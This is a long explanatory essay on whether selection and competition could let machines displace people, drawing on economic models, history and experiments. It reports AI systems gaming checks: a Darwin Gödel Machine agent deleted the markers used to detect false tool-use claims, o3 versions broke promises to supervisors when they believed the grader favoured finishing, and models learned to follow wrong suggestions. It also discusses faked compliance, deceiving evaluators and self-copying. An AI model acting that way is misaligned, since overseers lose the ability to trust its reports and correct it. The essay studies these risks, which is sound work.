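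The only stable equilibrium is the one in which machines make nothing but machines. In the example, 300 machines get a third of a unit of electricity each, which is just enough for each to make one copy. No variant can make more than one copy, because copying already takes all the output, and any variant that makes fewer dies out. People still own every firm and all the electricity, but they have nothing to consume, and the electricity is worthless because no machine turns it into anything they want. Unlike in several other economic models of automation, ownership does not protect people here.

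### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem does not establish how quickly the outcome occurs. In the example with noisy readings, the fastest-spreading variant makes about 1 percent more copies and, starting at one in a million, needs about 2,800 generations to reach equal numbers. If the readings were ten times as accurate, it would need about 276,000. Better monitoring can therefore greatly delay the outcome, even if in theory it may not prevent it.

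The proof also requires errors to become gradually rarer as they approach the maximum size. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the variant with 1 percent extra copies 5 percent of the time, and its numbers would shrink by 4 percent per generation. Real measurement errors usually follow the pattern the proof requires, so the assumption is reasonable, but buyers can sometimes stop such variants from spreading even with imperfect measurements.

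A more doubtful assumption is that buyers are certain, in equilibrium, that every machine with a normal reading is ordinary. They therefore pay as much for a machine that reads 1.09 as for one that reads 1.00. Suppose a regulator instead scrapped the copies of every machine that read above 1.086, a level that only 1 percent of ordinary machines exceed. It would scrap 1 percent of ordinary copies but almost 3 percent of those made by the variant with 1 percent extra, which would then lose ground to ordinary machines by about 1 percent per generation. Even this crude rule would reverse the result in the example, but the model has no regulator or recalls.

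The contracts Cowen wanted could work similarly. If an AI paid in proportion to its reading, the random errors would cancel out on average, and even a tiny excess would cost it something. But this would only change the behaviour of an AI that responds to rewards, and the machines in the model follow a fixed rule. Cowen also suggested that rising costs might stop machines from copying themselves indefinitely. This objection is weaker, because the fixed supply of electricity already limits the number of machines, and the variant wins by outgrowing the others under that limit.

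Software in the model also copies itself whenever a machine makes hardware, but computer makers don't usually let a machine choose what to install on the machines it builds. A buyer who has an approved version of a program can also compare it with a copy bit by bit, which reveals any alteration even if the buyer understands neither file. This check would catch copying errors, but it wouldn't help if AI systems designed successors that were meant to be different. Ely and Szentes give the use of AI to train AI as a present-day example of what they have in mind.

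In Harris's model of such successors, people decide which AI systems get computing resources. If deceiving its evaluators gets an AI more resources than its ability alone would, selection favours both ability and deception. This makes Cowen's point that people will spread the AIs that please them less reassuring, since an AI can please people without serving them well. Harris suggests that allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgement may help.

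Ely and Szentes compare the two equilibria but don't model how an economy would get from one to the other. A machine that makes 1 percent more copies than normal is hard to spot. After ten such increases, a machine makes about 10 percent more copies than the original, and buyers who still compared it with the original would catch it about half the time. Small increases can add up without limit only if buyers' idea of a normal machine shifts along with them.

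People would also notice that they were getting poorer. By the time the example economy has 200 machines, consumption has fallen by a third. Anyone who could write new software could then make large profits by producing the goods that people lacked. This can't happen in the model because nobody in it can write new software, which may be its least realistic assumption about the near future.

### When people reward and punish AI

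Lo and Zhao's model gives people a more active role. Helping people costs an AI some of its growth, and people can respond by giving helpful AIs extra resources. Selection favours complete helpfulness if

r × B ≥ c

where c is the cost of helping, B is the reward, and r is how much likelier a helpful AI is than a selfish one to receive it. The condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with accurate rewards in place of relatedness. If people reward 90 percent of helpful AIs and 10 percent of selfish ones, r is 0.8, and a reward worth 15 percent of an AI's normal growth covers a cost of up to 12 percent.

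If the rewards are too small, helping people may still benefit an AI as a form of insurance. A fault in shared software can hit every copy of an AI at once, and people may prefer to restore the AIs that have helped them. This works only while AIs need people for repairs. If faults occur in 2 percent of generations and helping puts an AI at a 10 percent disadvantage, the incentive vanishes once the AI's capacity to repair itself reaches about a fifth of what people can provide. People may also stop checking which AIs are helpful and which are selfish, since everyone benefits from the checking whether or not they do any of it.

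A regulator with imperfect information can succeed, but not by punishing as harshly as possible. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, complying with the rules reduces an AI's growth by 10 percent, faking compliance by 15 percent, and spreading outside human control by 20 percent. Inspectors misjudge one AI in ten, and the penalty is a cut in an AI's number of copies. Real compliance wins only if that cut is between about 12 and 56 percent. AIs do better by ignoring the rules if the penalty is smaller, and if it is larger, honest AIs lose so many copies to mistaken punishments that fakers outgrow them.

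Lo and Zhao present these thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the quantities behind them are hard to estimate. They also assume that helpful AI makes the human population grow and selfish AI makes it shrink, without deriving either effect from an economic model.

### An AI with a control problem of its own

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans argues that a superintelligent AI might restrain itself. He starts from Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which takes over all the world's resources to do it. He places this AI in a "jungle economy", where the strong can take whatever they like from the weak. The AI begins with no power.

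Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. Such a specialist would become stronger than the paperclip AI and take all of the paperclip AI's resources for its own purposes. The paperclip AI predicts that this would leave it with no paperclips, so it never switches the specialist on. It does switch on research AIs, which can't seize anything. Because the paperclip AI has no power to take resources, it has to trade for them, and Gans concludes that people can't be worse off for its existence.

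Gans describes a real problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likewise puts an AI that builds a more intelligent successor in the same position as people who build AI, and compares both to a monarch choosing an heir. But a clever AI might write a better goal for its specialist than people could, such as gathering resources, handing them over and then stopping. Gans replies that the specialist could never be sure it had finished, so it would go on accumulating power. He accepts, however, that a takeover would again be possible if an AI could make itself more powerful while keeping its original goals.

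The paperclip AI also has no competitors. Companies keep building more capable AI despite the control problem, partly because their rivals do. Competing AIs might take the same risk for the same reason. If one took it and was lucky, its descendants could come to outnumber all the AIs that refused, as with Hanson's emulations. In Ely and Szentes's model, the machines that spread don't make any such decision, so foresight can't restrain them.

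The machines in Korinek's model can drive people to extinction just by outbidding them for land, so people are not necessarily safe even if AIs get everything they own by trade.

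## Historical cases of displacement and of restraint

Models can show how competition might displace people, but not that it would. History gives some independent evidence on both sides. Farmers replaced foragers across most of the world, and engines replaced working horses within about forty years. But some people have kept uncompetitive ways of life for a very long time, and governments have held back several technologies that some people wanted.

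### Farmers and foragers

The spread of farming is Assadi's main example of a change that competition produced and nobody chose. A field of crops feeds more people than the same area of wild land, so farming communities grew larger than foraging bands and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. The writer Jared Diamond called the switch to farming the worst mistake humans ever made. Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because people scattered across the Stone Age world had no way of making the decision together.

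Between 6500 and 4000 BCE, descendants of farmers from what is now western Turkey mixed with local foragers in Europe. DNA from ancient skeletons shows that the newcomers' ancestry replaced 70 to 100 percent of the foragers' ancestry, according to Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*.

LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, simulated farmers spreading across Europe and compared the results with the ancestry of 618 ancient people. In the best match, only about one farmer in 1,000 converted a forager each year, which made farming spread about 0.5 percent faster than it would have through the farmers' own growth and migration. If foragers had instead taken up farming by copying their neighbours, the way of life would have changed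 without a change in population. The frontier moved roughly a kilometre a year, or 25 kilometres in a generation, so hardly anyone alive at the time could have seen where the process was leading.

The evidence that farmers won by fighting is weaker. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, modelled the route through the Balkans into central Europe using 67 ancient genomes. They estimated that the farmers' effective population, a measure of size based on genetic diversity, was about five times the foragers'. They also inferred that direct competition was limited and that the two groups mixed more over time. In Denmark the population changed abruptly when farming arrived, but *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* does not establish how the foragers disappeared.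 Farmers may have displaced them mainly by outnumbering them.

Farmers do not seem to have lived better than the people they replaced. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights predicted from their genes. Relative to those predictions, early farmers were 3.8 cm shorter than the foragers who came before them, which suggests worse food or more disease in childhood. When the researchers adjusted more fully for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 cm, a difference that could be due to chance.

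Other evidence is mostly consistent with this. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found declining height in 14 analyses from several continents, although people in some regions stayed the same height or grew taller. Along the Nile, the frequency of tooth enamel defects, a sign of childhood illness or hunger, rose from about 40 to 70 percent when farming began, according to research cited in *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin*.

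Early farmers may have been smaller partly because they had larger families. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* found signs that early farmers in the central Mediterranean had children closer together, and suggests that their bodies put energy into reproduction at the expense of growth. This would help explain how farming spread despite its harms, since selection favours whatever leaves more surviving children, even if they are shorter and sicker. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 adult skeletons from central and southeast Europe and described a gradual recovery in health over 6,000 years, or about 240 generations.

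Competition can remove most of a population without anyone planning it, and can leave the winners worse off too. But foragers could become farmers and have children who farmed. People can use AI systems but can't become them, except perhaps through emulation, so they mostly lack this option.

### Working horses

The number of horses and mules on American farms was close to its peak in 1920. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, records the decline that followed.

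| Year | Horses and mules on US farms |
|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million |
| 1930 | 19.1 million |
| 1940 | 14.5 million |
| 1950 | 7.8 million |
| 1958 | 3.3 million |

The number fell by about 3 percent a year between 1920 and 1940, and by about 10 percent a year in the 1950s. Tractors increased from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, according to Southeast AgNet (2026).

Earlier machines had not displaced horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* points out that horses stayed central to the English and later the American economy for 600 years before 1900, despite enormous technological change. Railways even gave them more work, because horses hauled goods to and from the stations. An observer in 1900 could reasonably have concluded that new machines always created jobs for horses. Economists who expect human wages to keep rising because they have risen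 for two centuries may turn out to be right, but demand for horses lasted much longer than that and still collapsed once a machine could do nearly all of their work.

A reader commenting on *Learning (more) from horse employment history* suggests one reason human workers might fare differently from horses. In the reader's simple model, people stay employed at good wages if technology that makes them more productive improves fast enough relative to technology that replaces them. The reader guesses that nothing made horses much more productive between 1910 and 1960, whereas people keep getting better tools. But if those tools improve by 1 or 2 percent a year and full automation improves by 10 percent or more, human labour still becomes obsolete.

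Horses are also a difficult case for arguments that rely on comparative advantage. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, had argued that human-level AI would not make human labour worthless, and many readers replied that horses must have had a comparative advantage over engines in something. They probably did, but they also had to be fed, and early in the twentieth century feed for horses and mules took up about a quarter of America's harvested cropland. A farmer kept a horse only as long as its work was worth more than its keep, and a 1943 study that Csorba cites found that tractors cut operating costs per acre by up to half for some tasks. By 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still worked their animals did so for fewer than ten days a year.

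Unlike a person, a horse can't own property, vote or take an employer to court. Above all, its owner decides whether it eats and whether it breeds. Of the animals that disappeared from farms between 1948 and 1958, slaughterhouses turned about 40 percent into food for other animals, mostly dogs and cats. A person who loses her job may have savings, a pension or relatives, and no employer decides whether she has children.

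Once horses lost their work, they lost their existence too, because they had never had any control over events. The analogy gives no reason to think that people would lose control, but it does show what could happen to them if they did. It also fits some people better than others. For example, a landless labourer in a dictatorship without a welfare system has little to protect her except the value of her work.

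Matthew Lowenstein, who presented a paper on the obsolescence of the horse at the Hoover Institution, argues that neither trade nor competition among superintelligent AIs is likely to save humans from catastrophe. The history of farming supports his point about competition. Competition among farmers didn't help their horses, because a farmer who kept horses out of loyalty had higher costs than his neighbours. Several million horses still live in the United States, mostly because people enjoy riding, racing and owning them.

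### Ways of life that lasted

Some uncompetitive ways of life have survived without any agreement to protect them. Foragers on the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, may have faced no competition from farmers for thousands of years because ships weren't good enough to reach the islands. Assadi calls this a strong defensive advantage, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it.

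The advantage disappeared as ships improved. After Britain founded a penal colony on the Andaman Islands in 1858, disease and violence reduced the Great Andamanese, a group of peoples there, from several thousand to a few dozen. The people of North Sentinel Island still live by foraging and attack visitors with spears and arrows, but those weapons would not stop a modern army. They remain alone because India forbids anyone to approach, and a later government could lift the ban. Their case shows that a much stronger society may leave a weaker one in peace when it gives up very little by doing so. Humans might survive among machines in the same way, but they could not force the machines to keep leaving them alone.

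Land that farmers couldn't easily use also protected foragers. Olalde and colleagues found that people in the wetlands and river valleys of what are now the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany kept about half their forager ancestry for 3,000 years longer than people in most of Europe. They hunted and fished, grew some crops, and took in women from farming communities. All the men tested from the early and middle farming periods carried Y chromosomes typical of foragers, while most of the DNA that passes only from mothers came from farmers. Around 2500 BCE a new population arrived and replaced more than 80 percent of the local ancestry. People competing with machines would have fewer such refuges, because machines could work in deserts, on the sea floor and in space.

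Low fertility is a more puzzling case, because natural selection acts very directly on the number of children people have. Couples in most rich countries have too few children to replace themselves, although they could afford to feed many more. In *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Assadi discusses the argument that Hanson illustrated with the Hutterites, but uses the Amish of North America, another religious group with large families. The Amish number about 400,000, and their population has doubled roughly every twenty years. At that rate, there would be as many Amish in just under two centuries as there are Americans today.

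Assadi is unsure about the argument and recommends a paper against it, which argues that parents can pass on a preference for large families without the population growing in the long run. Suppose couples in a community have six children each. If all the children stay, the community triples in a generation, but if two-thirds leave and adopt their neighbours' habits, it doesn't grow. The families that stay may also get smaller. The evidence can't yet settle the matter, because fertility has been below replacement in most rich countries only since about the 1970s, and selection on human families would take much longer than two generations to show.

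People can make such choices now because they have slack, meaning incomes far above subsistence. This is the first of Assadi's two conditions for today's freedom from competitive pressure, and he doubts it will last. The laws of nature don't change, so there is probably a best way of doing most tasks, and technology will improve more slowly as it approaches that limit. If the population keeps growing after that, income per head will fall back towards subsistence. Hanson calls the present a "dreamtime", in which people can hold beliefs that don't help them survive. Assadi says his own opinions about a rebellion in Russia have almost no effect on his evolutionary fitness, whereas a poor fisherman who is wrong about where the fish are goes hungry.

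This return to poverty looks far from certain for biological humans at today's birth rates. It is much more likely for digital minds that can copy themselves, like Hanson's emulations.

Assadi's second condition is rapid technological change, which hides selection. Suppose strict rules on nuclear power lower a country's growth by 0.1 percentage points a year. After a century the country is about 10 percent poorer than it would have been, which rivals may hardly notice, and by then new sources of energy may have made the rules irrelevant. If technology stood still, the loss would keep accumulating, and after a thousand years the country would be 63 percent poorer. The present is therefore weak evidence of how strong selection would be in a more stable world, or among software, which could go through thousands of generations before the technology around it changed.

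### Technologies that governments held back

Isolation and slack protect people only by luck. Governments have also restrained some technologies on purpose, with varying success.

| Technology | What a defector stood to gain | How visible defection was | How many actors mattered | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals that destroy ozone | Slightly cheaper refrigerators, foams and sprays | High, since instruments can measure the gases in the air | A few dozen producing countries | Production almost ended |
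| Human reproductive cloning | A genetic copy of a person, and fame | Low until somebody announced a birth | Any well-equipped fertility laboratory | No confirmed birth |
| Nuclear weapons | Protection against invasion | Fairly high, since making the fuel takes large plants | A few dozen states with enough industry | Nine states have them |
| Biological weapons | A weapon that rivals had given up | Very low, since vaccine factories use similar equipment | Two superpowers and a number of smaller states | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |

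The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, worked best. Violators had little to gain and a good chance of being noticed. Manufacturers could switch to substitutes at modest cost, members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich countries helped poor ones pay for the change. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years. Others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

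Restraint on human cloning is harder to explain by fear of detection, because a laboratory could keep a pregnancy secret. Assadi notes that very different countries have adopted similar rules on cloning. Hanson sees such similarities as a sign that national elites are merging into a single global one. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Assadi doubts that there is a strong trend toward this, since many countries also banned alcohol in the early twentieth century. A simpler explanation for the restraint is that few people want a clone and attempts to clone animals often fail. One scientist can still defy a broad consensus. In 2018 He Jiankui announced in China that he had helped create the first babies with edited genes, and a court later sent him to prison.

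Nuclear weapons offered much more, so restraint was only partial. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and American and Soviet promises to defend allies helped prevent this. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors compliance, also helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from any it finds trying to build a bomb. But the treaty let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, and four other states acquired them anyway. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but Assadi points out that its weapons give it far more influence than that ratio suggests. A similar agreement on AI might keep most countries out of the race without slowing the leaders.

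The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

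This is the clearest failure of the four, but the Soviet Union gained little from it. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and did not fall behind, because both countries already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Cheaters displace those who keep an agreement only if the forbidden technology gives them a lasting advantage.

### What differs with machine minds

None of these technologies offered continuing economic growth. A cheaper coolant saves money on each refrigerator but doesn't make the economy grow faster every year, and a nuclear arsenal costs money to maintain. Machine minds could do useful work and help build more machines, so a country that refused them would give up more each year. If refusal lowered annual growth by 10 percentage points, the country would fall about as far behind in one year as it would in a century under the nuclear rules in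 the earlier example. After ten years, a rival that started at the same size would have an economy 2.6 times as large.

Large differences in growth have changed the balance of power before. Assadi estimates that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent, and took it from a marginal to a leading position in world politics. Japan's rulers restricted contact with most of the outside world for more than two centuries, until an American naval force arrived in 1853 and pressed them to open the country. Japan kept its independence, but only by industrialising rapidly. Its experience is a better guide than the ozone treaty to what a country could lose by refusing machine minds, and it supports Bostrom's claim that growing countries can force others to change.

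Machine minds would also be easier to detect at some stages than at others. Training the most capable models takes large data centres that use a great deal of electricity, which makes it hard to hide, like making fuel for nuclear weapons. Copying a finished model leaves much less evidence, and the same computers can run permitted and forbidden programs, just as a vaccine factory can produce biological weapons.

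Two differences favour restraint. Stone Age foragers couldn't foresee the effects of farming or talk to one another across a continent, whereas governments today can, to some extent, foresee the effects of AI and talk to one another. Farmers also had no reason to fear their crops, but a government may fear that machines it can't control would take power from it too. This fear could make leaders hold back even from something profitable, provided they believed the danger was near and their rivals shared the fear.

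## Experiments with selection among programs and AI models

A computer can run thousands of generations of programs in a day, so researchers can watch selection act on software, then change the rules and repeat the experiment.

### Tierra

The biologist Tom Ray built Tierra around 1990 to see whether evolution would happen inside a computer. He wrote a program of 80 instructions that did nothing except copy itself, and placed it in an empty block of memory. Its descendants competed for memory and processor time. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, mostly the oldest and those that had made errors. The system also occasionally changed an instruction at random, so some copies differed from their parents. Ray set the programs no task, and a program left descendants if it copied itself before the reaper deleted it.

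Shorter programs soon spread because they took less time to copy. Then programs of only 45 instructions appeared that had no copying code. Tierra let programs run a neighbour's instructions but not alter them, and these parasites used the copying code of full-length programs nearby. A parasite could copy itself almost 1.8 times as fast as its host. With plenty of hosts and free memory, parasites would multiply about 470-fold in the time hosts took to multiply 32-fold. But they couldn't take over completely, because a parasite can't reproduce without a host nearby.

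Hosts evolved resistance to the parasites, which then evolved ways around it. Some hosts captured the processor time of any parasite that tried to use them, and used it to copy themselves. After these hosts had wiped out the parasites, the programs that spread were ones that could reproduce only with the help of similar neighbours, followed by cheats that exploited the helpers. Müller and colleagues conclude from decades of digital evolution that selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

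Ray chose none of these outcomes, but his rules influenced them. Short programs had an advantage when every program got the same processor time, but not when he allotted time in proportion to length. He also ran everything on a simulated computer whose instructions real machines could not execute, so a program would have been useless data outside Tierra.

Tierra is good evidence that programs can evolve to exploit each other without intending to, but it is weaker evidence about commercial AI, because Tierra's programs did not have to satisfy users and could persist only by copying themselves.

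### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the system tests each change instead.

Each agent consisted of a language model and code that gave the model its tools and working methods. The model stayed the same, and only the code evolved. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high test scores and few offspring. The parent studied the records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposed an improvement and wrote it into a copy of its code. The system tested the new agent and added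 it to the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored badly.

The main tests were SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python software, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, after switching to the model o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, after switching to the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

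The last two rows use models that weren't used to evolve the agent for SWE-bench, so the improvements weren't specific to one model. For example, the agents had rewritten the editing tool to replace a few lines instead of a whole file, and had started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. When the first agent wrote all the changes, instead of the improved agents, progress soon slowed. When the system kept only the newest working agent, one bad change held back all the later ones. The best agent's ancestors included two that had scored worse than their parents, so keeping only the top scorers would have lost that line.

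People chose the tests, the rules of the archive and the method of picking parents, and the agents couldn't change any of them. Boudry therefore counts this as breeding, while Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards open evolution. Boudry is right about this experiment, because the agents reproduced by doing well on tests that people had set, whereas programs in Tierra reproduced by surviving among other programs.

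Later systems automate more of the process. In Hyperagents, which *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions, agents can also edit their procedure for modifying themselves. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of clades, which are groups made up of an agent and its descendants. An agent that is mediocre at the tasks can therefore still succeed by producing good successors.

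Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the agents they evolved for programming. But selection favours whatever passes the test, which may not be what the researchers wanted. When Sakana AI, a Tokyo company involved in the work, announced the system in 2025, it described a side experiment in which the researchers wanted agents to stop falsely claiming that they had used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims.

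### Training as selection

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a grader, usually an automatic check, scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The variants here are the different answers that one model might give. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation, which Hendrycks applied to populations of AI systems, also describes this process exactly. For a trait that can be read off the answer itself, such as flattery, it reduces to

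Change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

where s is the amount of the trait in an answer and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. A trait spreads if the answers that show it become more likely, whether or not the grader looks for it.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggestion from another person, and the grader rewarded correct answers without checking whether the model had followed the suggestion. In different runs the suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time. They then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one, while those trained on less accurate suggestions, or on none, ignored them.

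For example, a model that guesses at random among four options agrees with the suggestion a quarter of the time and is right a quarter of the time. If suggestions are right half the time, half of the model's correct answers agree with the suggestion, so a training step that kept only correct answers would raise agreement from 25 to 50 percent. If suggestions are right only a quarter of the time, a quarter of the correct answers agree, and the same step would leave agreement unchanged.

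Animal breeders have had similar surprises. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations some had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. Selection can also produce harmful traits, such as an AI model's tendency to agree with wrong suggestions, which developers may not notice if their tests contain mostly good suggestions.

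The Price equation describes a change but can't predict it, because the link between a trait and the reward may shift during training. Soubki and colleagues suggest measuring unwanted traits throughout training and subtracting a penalty for them from the reward, but this works only for traits that someone has thought to measure.

Selection in training also needs variation. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports on games in which a key usually works but an agent occasionally needs a hammer instead. When the agents switched to the hammer often enough for training to reward it, they learned to switch at better moments. When they rarely switched, training kept rewarding the key and removed a quarter to a half of the small probability they had given the hammer. Training can therefore eliminate a useful behaviour just because the model rarely tries it, and this may apply to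 caution too.

### Siding with the grader

A grader only approximates what developers want. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows their intent behaves the same as a model that does whatever the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two kinds of model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader.

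The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty; in the other's, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

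| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was the most honest of all when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so training had made the model's honesty depend on the grader rather than simply making the model worse.

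Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the conflict in the documents was only between users and developers, the results changed much less across versions, so later versions probably weren't just more impressionable.

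The results apply to programming tasks and to one run without safety training, so they don't measure the model that OpenAI released. They also may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways for this result to show what causes the effect.

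Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes models more likely to become reward-seeking, meaning that they do whatever the grader seems to reward.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 practice attempts, split evenly among different kinds of task. With ten kinds, each gets 1,000 attempts, which is plenty for a trick that works on only one kind to spread. With 5,000 kinds, each gets two attempts, so hardly any such trick can spread. In both cases, reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader rewards, can earn rewards on every attempt. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in tasks lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

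If the hypothesis is right, developers face a tradeoff, because varied training also makes models more widely useful. However, doing what the user asked also works across many kinds of task, and it scores lower than reward-seeking only where the grader rewards something else. If the grader is wrong on 5 percent of tasks, a model that always satisfies it can score 100 percent, while a model that always does what the developer wanted scores 95. A better grader narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Similarly, small measurement errors were enough to let self-promoting machines spread in Ely and Szentes's market.

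### Populations of agents

Selection can also act on whole agents that interact with one another. In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, agents earned money separately, so they had no occasion to cooperate. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), agents could cooperate by giving some of their money to another agent, which received twice the amount. They could also see how others had behaved recently. After each generation, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before devising their own.

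An agent that gave nothing saved money, but others could refuse to give to it. Groups of agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet became generous and ended up much richer than groups that used GPT-4o, which did not develop cooperation. Results also varied between runs with the same model, so cooperation depended partly on how the first agents happened to behave.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had AI models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Strategies that scored well became more common in later rounds. Google's Gemini models exploited trusting opponents and retaliated against those that betrayed them. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when surrounded by hostile opponents, which was disastrous for them.

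Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the rankings matter little now. But the experiments show that competition can reward either generosity or ruthlessness, depending on what agents know about one another and whom they meet. Neither experiment included people, so the results don't show whether agents that learn to cooperate with each other would be good partners for humans or collude against them.

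### Computer viruses

Self-copying programs have been spreading across the world's computers for more than forty years, outside any designed experiment. The Morris worm of 1988 infected several thousand machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. In 2017 WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many computers in British hospitals, before a researcher found a way to stop it spreading. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, was still turning up on old machines a decade later.

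Viruses have even fought over territory. In 2004 the Netsky worm deleted two of its rivals, Mydoom and Bagle, from the computers it infected.

Boudry considers computer viruses the closest existing thing to feral AI and finds their history encouraging. A new virus gains an advantage for a while, defenders study it and update their software, and the attackers try something else. He expects a similar contest with feral AI.

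Forty years without a takeover by computer viruses is weak evidence about programs that could write improved versions of themselves, because viruses barely evolve. They copy themselves and pass on their code, but they produce almost no useful variation of their own. A random change to the code of an ordinary program nearly always breaks it, and Ray had to design a special set of instructions for Tierra so that many altered programs would still run. Some viruses rearrange their code with every copy to hide from scanners, but they go on doing the same thing. Human authors add the new abilities, such as Netsky's ability to delete rivals.

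AI systems could supply that variation, since they can already write and test code. In laboratory tests, some AI models have also copied themselves to other computers without help. But feral AI would be harder to hide than a computer virus. A virus takes up very little space and can run unnoticed on an old laptop, while a capable model needs powerful computers, whose owners are likely to notice an intruder.

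Computer viruses have cost people a great deal of money, but they don't compete with people for work, and neither did the programs and models in these experiments. Tierra's programs competed with other programs, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents with their own relatives, and a model's answers with its other possible answers. People either set the rules or played no part. Nobody has put AI systems in open competition with people for a living, where the systems had to pay for their own hardware and electricity out of what they earned and the people could lose their livelihoods to them. Such an experiment would have to run for years, and few people would volunteer to take that risk.

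## Competition among firms and AI developers today

Ordinary markets come closest to the experiment that nobody has run. Firms decide every day whether to give a task to a person or to an AI system, and developers compete to supply the system. If competition is displacing biological minds, three things should already be visible, at least faintly:

- Firms that use AI grow at the expense of firms that don't, and people lose work.
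- People check and decide less in the tasks they give to AI, including the task of building better AI.
- The models that spread have traits that win customers and money, whether or not those traits are good for people.

### Firms that use AI

Census Bureau surveys show that a minority of American businesses use AI, though the share is well above average in the information sector, which includes software and publishing. In France, 67 percent of firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI, which produces text, code or images, at the start of the year (Genre and Parpais, 2026). The French figure is higher partly because the survey leaves out the smallest firms.

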